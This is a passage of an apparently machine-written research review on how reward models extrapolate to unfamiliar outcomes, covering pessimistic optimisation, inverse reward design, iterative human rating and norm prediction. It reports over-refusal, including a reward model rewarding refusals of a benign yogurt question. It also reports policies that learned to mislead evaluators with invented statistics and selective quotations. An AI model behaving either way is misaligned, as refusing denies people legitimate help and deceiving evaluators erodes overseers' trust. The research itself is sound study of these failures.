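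A KL penalty reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Suppose a policy starts out producing a bad outcome 0.1% of the time, and the reward model scores that outcome 10 points above everything else. Under the usual formula for the best penalised policy, that policy produces the bad outcome 96% of the time when the penalty strength β is 1, 13% when β is 2, and 0.7% when β is 5. A penalty as strong as the last would also hold back real improvements.

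### How networks behave far from their training data

The limit allows any error the data do not rule out, but actual networks may make only some of these errors. Researchers have found two different patterns in how network outputs change as inputs move away from the training data.

Linear growth occurs in ReLU networks, whose units pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. The output of such a network is made up of linear pieces, and the outermost pieces extend forever. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that if you keep scaling up almost any input, a classifier of this kind will approach 100% confidence in some category. The paper notes that the proof doesn't directly apply to images, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values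 have a maximum.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on curved functions and found that the linear behaviour starts almost immediately outside the training data, where a straight line fitted the networks' predictions almost perfectly. Such a network extrapolates correctly if the true function is also linear and the training data vary in every direction. If one feature is constant in the data, or always positive, the network can extrapolate incorrectly even when the true function is linear. In the accuracy-and-tone example, the data don't vary in every direction because all the rated answers lie on a single line.

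Xu and colleagues also found that graph neural networks could handle much larger graphs than they had trained on if their design already contained the nonlinear steps the task required, leaving only linear relationships to learn. This supports the idea that good pretrained features could help a reward model extrapolate, but it also means the model needs the right features beforehand.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern. Across eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, predictions tended to move towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. The constant was usually close to the best single prediction possible without using the input. They attribute this to a poor match between unfamiliar inputs and the patterns in the network's weights, so the signal from the input shrinks as it passes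 through the layers and fixed terms come to dominate the output.

This drift can make a system cautious. In one test by Kang and colleagues, a network predicted the reward for naming the object in a picture, which was 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common categories, always giving the same answer earns an average of −3.5. As they added noise to the pictures, the predicted reward for each answer moved towards −3.5, and the system declined more often. But the drift did not occur for adversarial inputs, which are designed to mislead the network, and Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet characterise when it will occur.

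### Which pattern applies to language-model reward models

Linear growth is unlikely to carry over to language models in its original form, because a sentence can't be multiplied by a thousand and because these models contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network to a standard size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, a single normalisation layer keeps the average output bounded however far the input is from the training data. In their small experiments with ordinary networks, outputs kept growing outside the training range without the layer but soon levelled off with it.

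We can also expect a limit on the scores of many reward models for a simpler reason. If the last step before the score normalises 4,096 features to a typical size of 1, the feature vector always has a length of about 64, so the score can never exceed about 64 times the length of the vector of final weights. But a reward model with limited scores can still rank the confident, inaccurate answer above the accurate ones.

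Drift towards a constant is more plausible for text, and it would often help, since a policy gains little from strange responses if they all receive a middling score. However, Kang and colleagues did not test networks trained on pairwise comparisons. The scores of those networks have no natural zero, so the theory does not determine the constant, and unfamiliar responses could drift to scores above or below those of ordinary answers. Even an average score would be too high for nonsense if the sensible answers to a difficult prompt scored below average.

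Direct evidence from language models shows more varied behaviour than either pattern. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a reward model for harmlessness that gave high scores for refusing to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" A second harmlessness model, not used to train the policy, penalised the same refusals. In rated responses to dangerous requests, refusing and being harmless often go together, as accuracy and tone do in the example. But the two models may have learned from different ratings, so their disagreement is not clear evidence of underspecification.

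A reward model can also fail when the change is much smaller than a new topic. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies edits that reverse the model's preference between two responses without changing their substance or which one people prefer. Training on the ratings evidently had not taught the model to ignore those edits.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) shows that ratings can affect a reward model's scores on questions well outside the subjects rated. Its experiments used 1,000 pairs of responses, one harmful and one sound, giving advice on subjects such as medicine, careers and home safety. Reward models that learned to prefer the harmful advice also preferred harmful answers to general, open-ended questions. A comparison model trained the same way on a harmless preference about politeness did not. Language models fine-tuned on the same harmful pairs were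 affected much less than the reward models.

The reward models in this result seem to have learned something general about harm, as the defenders of learned concepts would expect. The result fits neither runaway scores nor a retreat to a constant. But the pairs fitted a narrower lesson about advice equally well, so a developer who had checked only the advice questions would not have known which lesson the models had learned.

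### Whether worst cases say much about trained networks

Defenders of reward models can reply that these arguments show what could happen, not what usually does. Countless functions may fit the ratings and behave absurdly elsewhere, but training by gradient descent, the standard method, does not arrive at one of them at random. For example, Ziomek and colleagues prove that if we know only that a network minimises its training error, its outputs elsewhere can be arbitrarily large, even with normalisation layers. They can guarantee a bound on those outputs only by taking into account how training starts and proceeds.

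This reply succeeds against the most sweeping version of the argument. That a bad function fits the data is not evidence that training will find it, and a reward model trained on accurate, confident answers might well penalise a confident falsehood because of what it learned from text beforehand. Skalse and colleagues' theorems are consistent with this, since they cover only what the comparisons determine, not what inductive bias adds.

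However, some of the evidence doesn't involve a worst-case construction. The eye-pressure predictors came from ordinary choices between similar genetic variants, and Tien and colleagues trained their reward models in the usual way on data that included all the relevant features. Normal inductive bias wasn't enough in either case. Pretraining gives language models a better starting point than those systems had, but the refusals to discuss yogurt show that it doesn't always lead to a sensible score.

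Optimisation also makes unusual errors matter more than they would in a random sample. D'Amour and colleagues show this with a simplified network in which many versions have the same test error. For any one version, they could find a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled its error but barely affected an independently trained version. Training pushes a policy towards high scores rather than towards errors, and the policy can only try responses it is able to produce, so it is less dangerous than a deliberate attacker. But it trains against one particular reward model, and it can find that model's mistakes even if most other models with the same test accuracy don't share them.

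## The case for reward models that act on their own uncertainty

Some researchers accept that ratings don't always determine the value of an unfamiliar outcome, but think a system can still act sensibly without a correct score, as long as it can detect that its score is unreliable and choose something safer. Their argument assumes the system already has a measure of uncertainty, such as a set of plausible reward functions, and concerns how the system should use it.

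### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for rewards that a designer writes by hand. In its example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, with only these kinds of terrain in mind. The robot later comes across lava, which Alice's reward doesn't penalize, so if it takes the reward literally, it drives straight through.

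Their method treats the stated reward as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the setting they have in mind. For each candidate w for the true reward, this gives a probability that Alice would have written the reward she did:

P(stated reward | w) ∝ exp(c × V)

V is the average value, measured by w, of the behaviour that the stated reward produces on the training maps. A larger c means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then turns these probabilities into a probability for each candidate.

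If Alice really wanted the robot on the grass, her stated reward would have produced bad behaviour on the training maps, so a candidate that values grass highly becomes unlikely. But no training map contains lava, so candidates that value a lava square at −10, 0 and 10 explain Alice's choice equally well. Her leaving lava out is therefore no evidence that it is harmless, and if these candidates were equally probable beforehand, they still are.

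Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw a sample of candidates and choose the route with the best worst case. Crossing a lava square then counts as −10, so the robot goes round unless the detour would reduce its reward by more than that. If the robot averaged the candidates instead, the lava square would count as 0, the average of −10, 0 and 10, and the robot would drive through it as before.

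Finding the worst case requires a reference point, because these rewards have no natural zero. If every candidate reward gives the robot's starting position a value of 0, the robot tends to stay there when it is very uncertain. The researchers also tried using the average features of the robot's behaviour on the training maps as the reference point. This worked best in their preliminary comparison, and they attribute the result to the similarity between the training and test maps.

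The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The method reliably avoided the lava when one of the robot's inputs identified it. In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements for each square, none of which was a label for lava. It still avoided lava if the stated reward was a linear function of those measurements. Results were worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

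The candidate reward functions must also include one close to the true reward. If the robot identified terrain only by its red, green and blue values, no weighted sum of those values might penalise lava and still score the other terrain correctly. The method could then assign low uncertainty to a wrong reward.

The same reasoning carries over from a written reward to ratings, which are evidence about what evaluators want among the outcomes they saw.

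### Penalising distance from the ratings

Pessimistic optimisation applies this to comparisons by training the policy on a deliberately low estimate of the reward. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed it for a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. For a response with features φ, the pessimistic score is

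θ·(φ − v) − f × D(φ), where D(φ) = √[(φ − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ − v)]

The first term is the ordinary score, where θ contains the weights that best fit the ratings and v is a reference point, such as the most common feature vector in the data. The second term is the penalty, and f sets its size. The matrix Σ records how much the two responses in the rated pairs differed on each feature and combination of features. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the formula defined when some feature never differed.

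Suppose the responses differ by one unit on feature 1 alone in 99% of rated pairs, and by one unit on feature 2 alone in the other 1%. Ignoring λ, a new response one unit from the reference point on feature 1 has a distance D of about 1. One unit on feature 2 gives a distance of 10, and two units give 20. The penalty grows with the size of the departure and with how rarely evaluators compared responses that differed in a similar way. In the accuracy-and-tone example, where no rated pair separated the two features, the penalty for separating them grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

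The guarantee follows in three steps. If f is large enough, the true weights very probably lie within the range that the ratings allow, and then no pessimistic score is above the true value. The chosen policy is therefore worth at least its pessimistic score. That score is at least as high as the best policy's pessimistic score, which is below the best policy's true value by at most twice its penalty. So

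loss compared with the best policy ≤ 2 × f × D(best policy)

This assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features and that evaluators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. For the limit to be useful, the ratings must also cover the best policy's features well, so that its D is small. Zhu and colleagues point out that the guarantee also holds with any other policy in place of the best one. Pessimistic optimisation will therefore do nearly as well as any policy that the ratings cover well, but it has no useful guarantee of coming close to a much better policy that lies far from the ratings.

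They also constructed a case with four possible actions in which a policy that maximises the best-fitting reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many ratings there are. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of ratings. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that this sort of failure happens because an option with very little data can look best by luck, even when another good option has plenty of data.

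The formula for f is too loose to give a usable penalty for a language model. With 4,096 features, the 64,832 comparisons in OpenAI's summary dataset, scores between −5 and 5, and 95% confidence, f is about 38 times an unspecified constant, so the penalty would outweigh the scores. Zhu and colleagues also say their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward is a neural network. They suggest using a penalty for moving away from the starting policy instead, such as the KL penalty.

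More recent work adapts pessimism to the methods that developers use. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) argues that both DPO and ordinary RLHF treat an estimated reward as if it were exact. Both methods favour a response with a slightly higher estimated reward than another, even if that estimate is far less certain. The paper builds pessimism into DPO to address this.

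Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply pessimism when selecting among a policy's responses. They replace the KL penalty with one that makes the ratio of a response's new probability to its starting probability rise in proportion to its score instead of exponentially. This reduces the influence of a few overrated responses. They prove that drawing more samples beyond a certain point does no harm under this method, although it can under best-of-n.

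### How the size of the penalty changes the choice

Suppose three reward models give a new outcome scores of 0, 5 and 10, and all three give a familiar outcome a score of 4. The new outcome's scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of √(50/3), or about 4.1. A simple cautious rule ranks outcomes by the mean minus one standard deviation. The table compares this rule with three alternatives.

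| Rule | New outcome | Familiar outcome | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 4 | New |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 5 − 4.1 = 0.9 | 4 | Familiar |
| Lowest score | 0 | 4 | Familiar |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 5 + 4.1 = 9.1 | 4 | New |

The familiar outcome keeps its score under every rule because the models all give it the same score. The cautious rule can still favor a new outcome. If the three models had scored the new one 6, 11 and 16, the rule would have given it 6.9, and it would have won. In the original case, the new outcome would also have won if the rule had subtracted less than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

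Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, connect several of these rules through one formula, in which r stands for the scores from the different models:

cautious score = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

The formula gives the result of letting an adversary shift probability towards the low scores, subject to a penalty that β controls. When β is very large, the adversary can shift little probability, so the result is close to the mean. As β approaches 0, the result approaches the lowest score. For scores of 0, 5 and 10, the result is 4.6 when β is 20, 3.5 when β is 5 and 1.1 when β is 1. The choice switches to the familiar outcome when β falls below about 8.

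A common shortcut subtracts a multiple of the variance, the square of the standard deviation, from the average score. Hahami and colleagues show that this matches the formula exactly if the scores follow a bell curve, but can otherwise subtract too much. They estimate the variance by dividing the sum of squared deviations from the average by one less than the number of models, which gives 25 here. With β at 1, the shortcut gives 5 − 25/2 = −7.5, although no model scored the outcome below 0.

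They also derive an optimistic version of the formula, which raises the score of an uncertain outcome. With β at 5, it gives 6.5. A measure of uncertainty therefore doesn't determine whether to be cautious.

### What caution gives up

If the new outcome is worth 10 points, choosing the familiar one, which is worth 4, loses 6 points. If the new outcome is worth 5, choosing the familiar one loses 1 point, and if the new outcome is worth 0, choosing the familiar one saves 4 points. If the three values are equally likely, choosing the familiar outcome loses an average of 1 point per choice.

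*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that if the probabilities are right, choosing the option with the highest expected value does at least as well on average as any other rule, including a pessimistic one. Correct probabilities already account for the chance that an option looks good only by luck. The case for pessimism is stronger when the probabilities may be wrong, or when a guarantee against large losses matters more than the average result.

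Optimism can also protect against the worst case. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) studied choices among a fixed set of options using only existing data, and showed that suitably adjusted pessimistic and optimistic rules both achieve the best possible worst-case performance, up to a constant factor. Which rule does better varies from case to case.

Avoiding unfamiliar outcomes does the most harm when a system is meant to find something new. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids regions with little data even if their true value is high. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their lava-avoiding robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold". Under Zhu and colleagues' formula, the further an outcome lies from the ratings, the larger its predicted gain has to be. A rule that always prefers the familiar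 cannot find unfamiliar kinds of improvement, such as AlphaGo's Move 37. The problem can also sustain itself, because evaluators cannot rate outcomes that the system never produces.

Caution can even leave a system with no basis for choosing. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes a case in which every prompt has two possible answers. For all prompts but one, the first answer is good and the second may be bad. For the remaining prompt, whose identity is unknown, the second is good and the first may be bad. On a new prompt, either answer could be the bad one, so the pessimistic rule scores both 0. Yet always choosing the first answer would be wrong on at most one prompt. Pessimism works in another of the paper's examples, where the answers have a known order from safest to riskiest and only the cut-off between good and bad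 is unknown.

Some researchers are trying to make cautious methods less restrictive. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), which concerns replies to online reviews, attributes "excessive conservatism" in DPO to the requirement to keep the policy's probabilities close to those of a reference policy. It proposes constraining the policy's support instead, meaning the set of responses it may produce. A rare but good response within that set could then become common, though this still doesn't help with responses outside the set.

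Using the same scores more cautiously can avoid some bad choices, but it can't supply missing information about a rare response. Huang and colleagues show a limit on how well any method can select responses from a policy using an imperfect reward model. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the reward model's average squared error is 0.0001, and the policy writes the best response once in 10,000 attempts. In the worst case, every method loses at least 0.25, even though the reward model's typical error is about 0.01.

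### Weighing stakes, acting reversibly and asking

Defenders of caution can reply that the penalty should depend on what is at stake. A system could use a small penalty when the risk is an awkward summary and a large one when lava could destroy the robot. It could also put the stakes directly into the scores. If the new outcome's worst possible value were −100 instead of 0, its mean would be about −28, and even the ordinary rule would reject it. However, this requires the system to know roughly how bad the unfamiliar outcome could be. Alice's robot did not know this about lava, and a worst-case rule protected it only because some of the candidate rewards happened to penalise lava heavily.

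Another reply is that a system can try new outcomes when mistakes can be undone. Suppose the choice between the new and familiar outcomes comes up ten times, and one trial reveals the new outcome's value. Always choosing the familiar outcome earns 40 points. Trying the new one first and then keeping whichever is better earns about 62 on average, because the first trial averages 5 and each of the other nine rounds averages 6.3. Here uncertainty is a reason to try the new outcome. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) contrasts learning from a fixed dataset with learning when a system can collect new data. The usual advice is to subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from the estimate in the first case and to add it in the second.

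The calculation depends on seeing the result clearly and being able to undo it. A chatbot can replace a bad draft before anyone reads it, but it can't withdraw advice that someone has already followed. In addition, staying put, as the cautious robot does, is safe only where doing nothing is harmless.

The system could also ask an evaluator before acting. If the answer revealed the new outcome's true value, the system could take the better option and average 6.3 points, compared with 5 for taking the new outcome without asking and 4 for refusing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be essential. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) added such questions to their method, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combined batches of questions with cautious planning.

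Zhu and colleagues show that the distance in their penalty can also guide which questions to ask. A system that can collect more ratings would ask evaluators to compare the pair of responses whose difference in features is least covered by existing ratings. In the two-feature example, that means a pair that differs on feature 2. Each answer reduces the penalty on similar responses, so the system can choose them if they turn out to be good.

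## The case for going back to evaluators when outcomes are new

A cautious system queries an evaluator occasionally. Other researchers would have evaluators routinely rate new kinds of outcome as the policy starts to produce them, and have developers retrain the reward model on the new ratings. The reward model then never has to extrapolate far, because the rated outcomes keep up with those the policy produces.

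### Rating behaviour while it changes

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a system of this kind for simulated robots and Atari video games. While the policy acted and trained on the reward model's scores, a person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. The person could prefer one clip, call the two equally good or mark them as incomparable, in which case the system dropped the pair. The reward model applied the Bradley-Terry formula to each clip's total score and allowed for a 10% chance that the person had answered at random. The system favoured pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

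Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison and spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task. They judged less than 1% of what the policy did. Policies trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward in all eight robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In Q*bert, the policy never got past the first level. In the driving game Enduro, the policy trained on human comparisons did better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score, because the contractors gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car.

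The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Nobody had a reward function for backflips, and it is not clear how to write one. The researchers themselves answered 900 queries in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and do it again. An untrained robot presumably did nothing that looked like a backflip, so at first the researchers could only favour movements that were slightly closer to one. Later they could compare real attempts.

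Christiano and colleagues tested whether the timing of the ratings mattered by collecting comparisons only at the beginning of training. A program answered the queries using the true reward, so human error can't explain the results. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and policies trained on it sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The researchers concluded that feedback has to continue during training.

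Like Tien and colleagues' networks, those reward models had no pretraining on text, so a language model might perform better if the ratings stopped. But continuing to collect ratings was cheap in this case. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

### Repeated rounds for chatbots

A chatbot's answer takes longer to judge than a two-second clip, and developers have usually collected new ratings in rounds. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and they blamed a shortage of rated answers of that quality. To fix this, they trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers compare its answers. They added these comparisons to the old ones,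 trained new reward models on the combined data, used those to train a new policy, and repeated the process. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so they showed crowdworkers answers from several versions of the policy, taken from different stages of training.

They also checked that the improvement did not come simply from more data. One policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models, and another from a dataset of the same size, split about equally between early models, best-of-n selection and the repeatedly retrained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence for rating better answers as they become available, but a third of the new mixture came from best-of-n, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of rating the retrained policies.

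The final reward model was less accurate on newer comparisons, scoring 74% on answers from early models, 70% on those from best-of-n and 67% on those from retrained policies. Bai and colleagues interpret this as a sign that good answers are harder to tell apart. If evaluators also become less consistent when both answers are good, the reward model will learn less from each new comparison. Even after several rounds, the crowdworkers' preferences did not match the reward model's predictions, and changes in the policy's answers explained a significant part of the difference.

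New ratings also help only if developers ask raters the right question. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers provoke a chatbot and then pick the more harmful of two answers. The reward model could learn what to avoid from these choices, but very little about what an excellent answer to a harmful request would be. Earlier versions of the chatbot had responded to almost anything sensitive with the same exaggerated caution, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. More comparisons of the same kind would not have fixed this. The researchers planned to ask crowdworkers for the best answer instead, so that a model could learn to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it.

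By 2023, some large companies routinely ran rounds of this kind. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Anthropic and the Meta team behind the language model Llama 2 typically ran them weekly. Meta's team began with 1.5 million existing comparisons and kept them in the training data throughout. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes repeated collection as a way to reduce errors on unfamiliar outcomes, but notes that the data, models and training details behind both companies' results were not fully public. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the procedure effective, but it is expensive, which is one reason Ackermann and colleagues, among others, have more recently tried to get more out of old ratings.

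### Asking about imagined outcomes

Evaluators in these systems rate only what a policy has already done. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) have them rate computer-generated hypothetical behaviour before any policy acts on the reward model. Their example is the trolley problem, in which a driver can divert a train from a track with people on it to another track. Someone who wants to minimise deaths and someone who refuses on principle to cause one will agree on whether to divert the train if the other track is empty, or if it has more people on it than the current one. Ratings of those cases can't show which view the evaluator holds. A case with five people ahead and one on the other track would show it, but might never come up in training.

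A method called ReQueST first trains a model of the environment to predict what will happen after each action. The model learns from recorded behaviour, which in the experiments came mostly from random actions. The method then searches for imagined sequences of events that would be useful to ask the user about, and the user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. An ensemble of reward models trains on the labels, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. A system starts acting on the learned reward only after this process ends.

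The search looks for a sequence τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful the question is, p is the probability of the sequence under the environment model, and λ controls how realistic it has to be. Suppose one sequence has a usefulness of 3 and a log probability of −10, and another has 2 and −1. With λ at 0, the first wins by 3 to 2. With λ at 0.2, the scores are 1 and 1.8, and the more realistic question wins.

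Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J. The first favours sequences on which the ensemble disagrees, and the second favours sequences unlike those already labelled. The third favours sequences with high predicted rewards, so that the user can catch outcomes that the reward model overrates. The fourth favours sequences with low predicted rewards, which supplies examples of unsafe behaviour that ordinary training rarely produces.

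They tested the method on three tasks with simulated users, which answered from the true reward. In the first, a classifier started with handwritten digits from 5 to 9 and then had to recognise digits from 0 to 4. In the second, the system had to navigate to a goal while avoiding a trap, starting far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. The third was a car-racing video game with images as input. The comparison methods collected labels only for behaviour that occurred in the training environment, produced either by a policy trained on the current reward model, much as in Christiano and colleagues' system, or by random actions.

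ReQueST's final performance was at least twice as good as that of the comparison methods. In the navigation task, it learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its system never entered the trap. The other methods learned to recognise none, and their systems got caught 75% of the time. The record of questions shows how this happened. The first demonstrations went up and to the right to reach the goal, and the reward model extrapolated that going further in that direction was even better. ReQueST therefore proposed positions in the far corner when it searched for high rewards. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before any system acted on it.

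However, ReQueST's advantage depended on a shift between the training and test environments. When the researchers tested the digit and navigation systems in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes did worse. It could also present evaluators with the right unfamiliar cases partly because its environment models already covered them. The researchers had trained the digit model on all ten digits, including the five missing from the training environment, and had written the rules of movement for the navigation task by hand.

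*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) applied the method with real people in a simulated three-dimensional world. It reports about a tenth as many instances of unsafe behaviour as reinforcement learning typically requires. This result depends on people being able to recognise unsafe or nearly unsafe states, and the paper does not establish how the method would work on a real robot.

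### Late ratings and incomplete descriptions

An environment model can't produce a question about something it can't represent. If a model of a kitchen leaves out fumes, none of the sequences it generates will show a robot poisoning someone by mixing two cleaning products. Searching for unfamiliar sequences doesn't necessarily solve this. In the digit task, the sequences that ReQueST selected for novelty were often grainy images of the same few digits. They helped at first, but dropping them improved results once the system had enough labels.

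If evaluators wait for an outcome to occur, the harm may also come before the rating. If a new version of a chatbot gives a dangerous kind of advice a thousand times a day and ratings are collected weekly, it can give about 7,000 such answers before the policy can change. Developers can reduce this risk by having crowdworkers test each version before its release, but only if the crowdworkers happen to ask about the subjects that draw out the dangerous advice. ReQueST avoids the harm while learning the reward, but the random behaviour used to train its environment model may itself be unsafe. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations or records of past failures for that stage.

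The evaluator also has to see what makes the outcome good or bad. A two-second clip of Pong can't show that a rally has gone on for ten minutes. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Q*bert were confusing and hard to judge, which may be why human feedback failed on that game. In car racing, the imagined sequences that scored best in ReQueST's search were incomprehensible, so the researchers had to restrict the search to sequences possible under the environment model. Some outcomes are too large to show in any clip. Reddy and colleagues note that a user may not be able to meaningfully evaluate the results of managing a public transit system or choosing a series of drug treatments.

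### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

Evaluators can be wrong even when they have all the relevant material, and training a policy on their approval may make this more likely. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after reading a model's argument for one of them. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

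The researchers trained two policies for the reading task, one with a reward model for that task and the other with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs. The policies barely improved at either task, but people approved of their answers more often. The table gives percentages before and after training. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both times.

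| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. They were no less careful than before, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs. The trained policies produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers, backed by invented statistics or selective quotations. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the students' tests.

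Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that ordinary training caused this. They found in the code that the policy for the reading task received only the beginning of each passage. GPT-4o estimated that at least 86% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut or withheld the passages again, the newer model learned little, although its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose.

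The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In a response published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, the original researchers say that cutting long inputs is common in practice. They had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

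The critique seriously weakens the claim that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but for unfamiliar outcomes the original conditions may be closer to the real situation than the corrected ones. A reward model that scores a proof in a new branch of mathematics may also lack the information needed to check the proof. The human evaluators in the study did have the passage, and in three minutes they still accepted most of the wrong answers from the trained reading policies. Simply sending such answers back to the same people to rate again would add many of those mistakes to the training data.

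More time or better tools might help evaluators. Wen and colleagues mention several ways language models can assist them, such as breaking a task into parts, writing tests, criticising an answer or debating it with another model. In 2024 they noted that researchers had mostly not tried these methods on subtle, misleading errors. An assistant that catches ordinary mistakes may not help much with answers that training has made convincing.

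### Filling the gaps from law and custom

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, look for the missing information outside the ratings. They compare a reward function to an employment contract. No contract can cover every event, and the parties sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to renegotiate when they know more. Repeatedly revising a reward function is the AI equivalent of renegotiation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also ask how contracts still work between renegotiations, when something happens that neither side has discussed.

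Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. It learns a route in an empty room, and later someone puts a vase in the way. The reward doesn't mention vases, so the robot knocks the vase over. A person paid by the box, under a contract that doesn't mention vases either, would walk round it because they know that courts and custom add implied terms to the contract. Anyone who ignored those terms might have to pay for the vase, might lose the job or a good reputation, or might feel ashamed.

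A rule against breaking things would not be enough. Nobody will care about the vase if the boxes contain medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, but the patients may care very much if the vase is sacred and they believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want the robot to predict whether the community would condemn an action in the circumstances, and to count predicted condemnation against the action, rather than have a particular community's norms programmed into it. People do something similar, and even children of two or three understand that a rule can apply in one context and not in another.

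They distinguish this from learning preferences, because a norm belongs to a group and emerges from how its members deal with one another. An evaluator who dislikes vases still knows that an employee shouldn't smash one. Evaluators can therefore give different ratings when asked "which outcome do you prefer?" than when asked "which would people here consider wrong?", and their answers to the second question may apply to more situations that they never thought about.

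*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to language models. It describes a reward model trained on human preferences as an incomplete contract, because the model reflects people's values only in the situations that developers or evaluators supplied. Unlike the box-carrying robot, a language model has already learned from text how people judge one another, but the text doesn't always show which community's judgment matters. The paper's example is a chatbot that suggests an evening at a bar to someone in a region where alcohol is prohibited.

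The proposal also moves some of the extrapolation into the model that predicts condemnation, which has to learn from past cases and can be wrong about a new one for the same reasons as a reward model. People face this difficulty too, and when custom gives no clear answer they can go to a lawyer or a court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether AI systems would need similar institutions of their own. For an outcome that no community has encountered, such as the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, there may be no settled norm to predict, and a court might rule only after the damage was done. Stanczak and colleagues deliberately don't specify a technical method, and describe turning these ideas into reliable methods as a new direction for research.

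## How accurate reward models are on unfamiliar inputs

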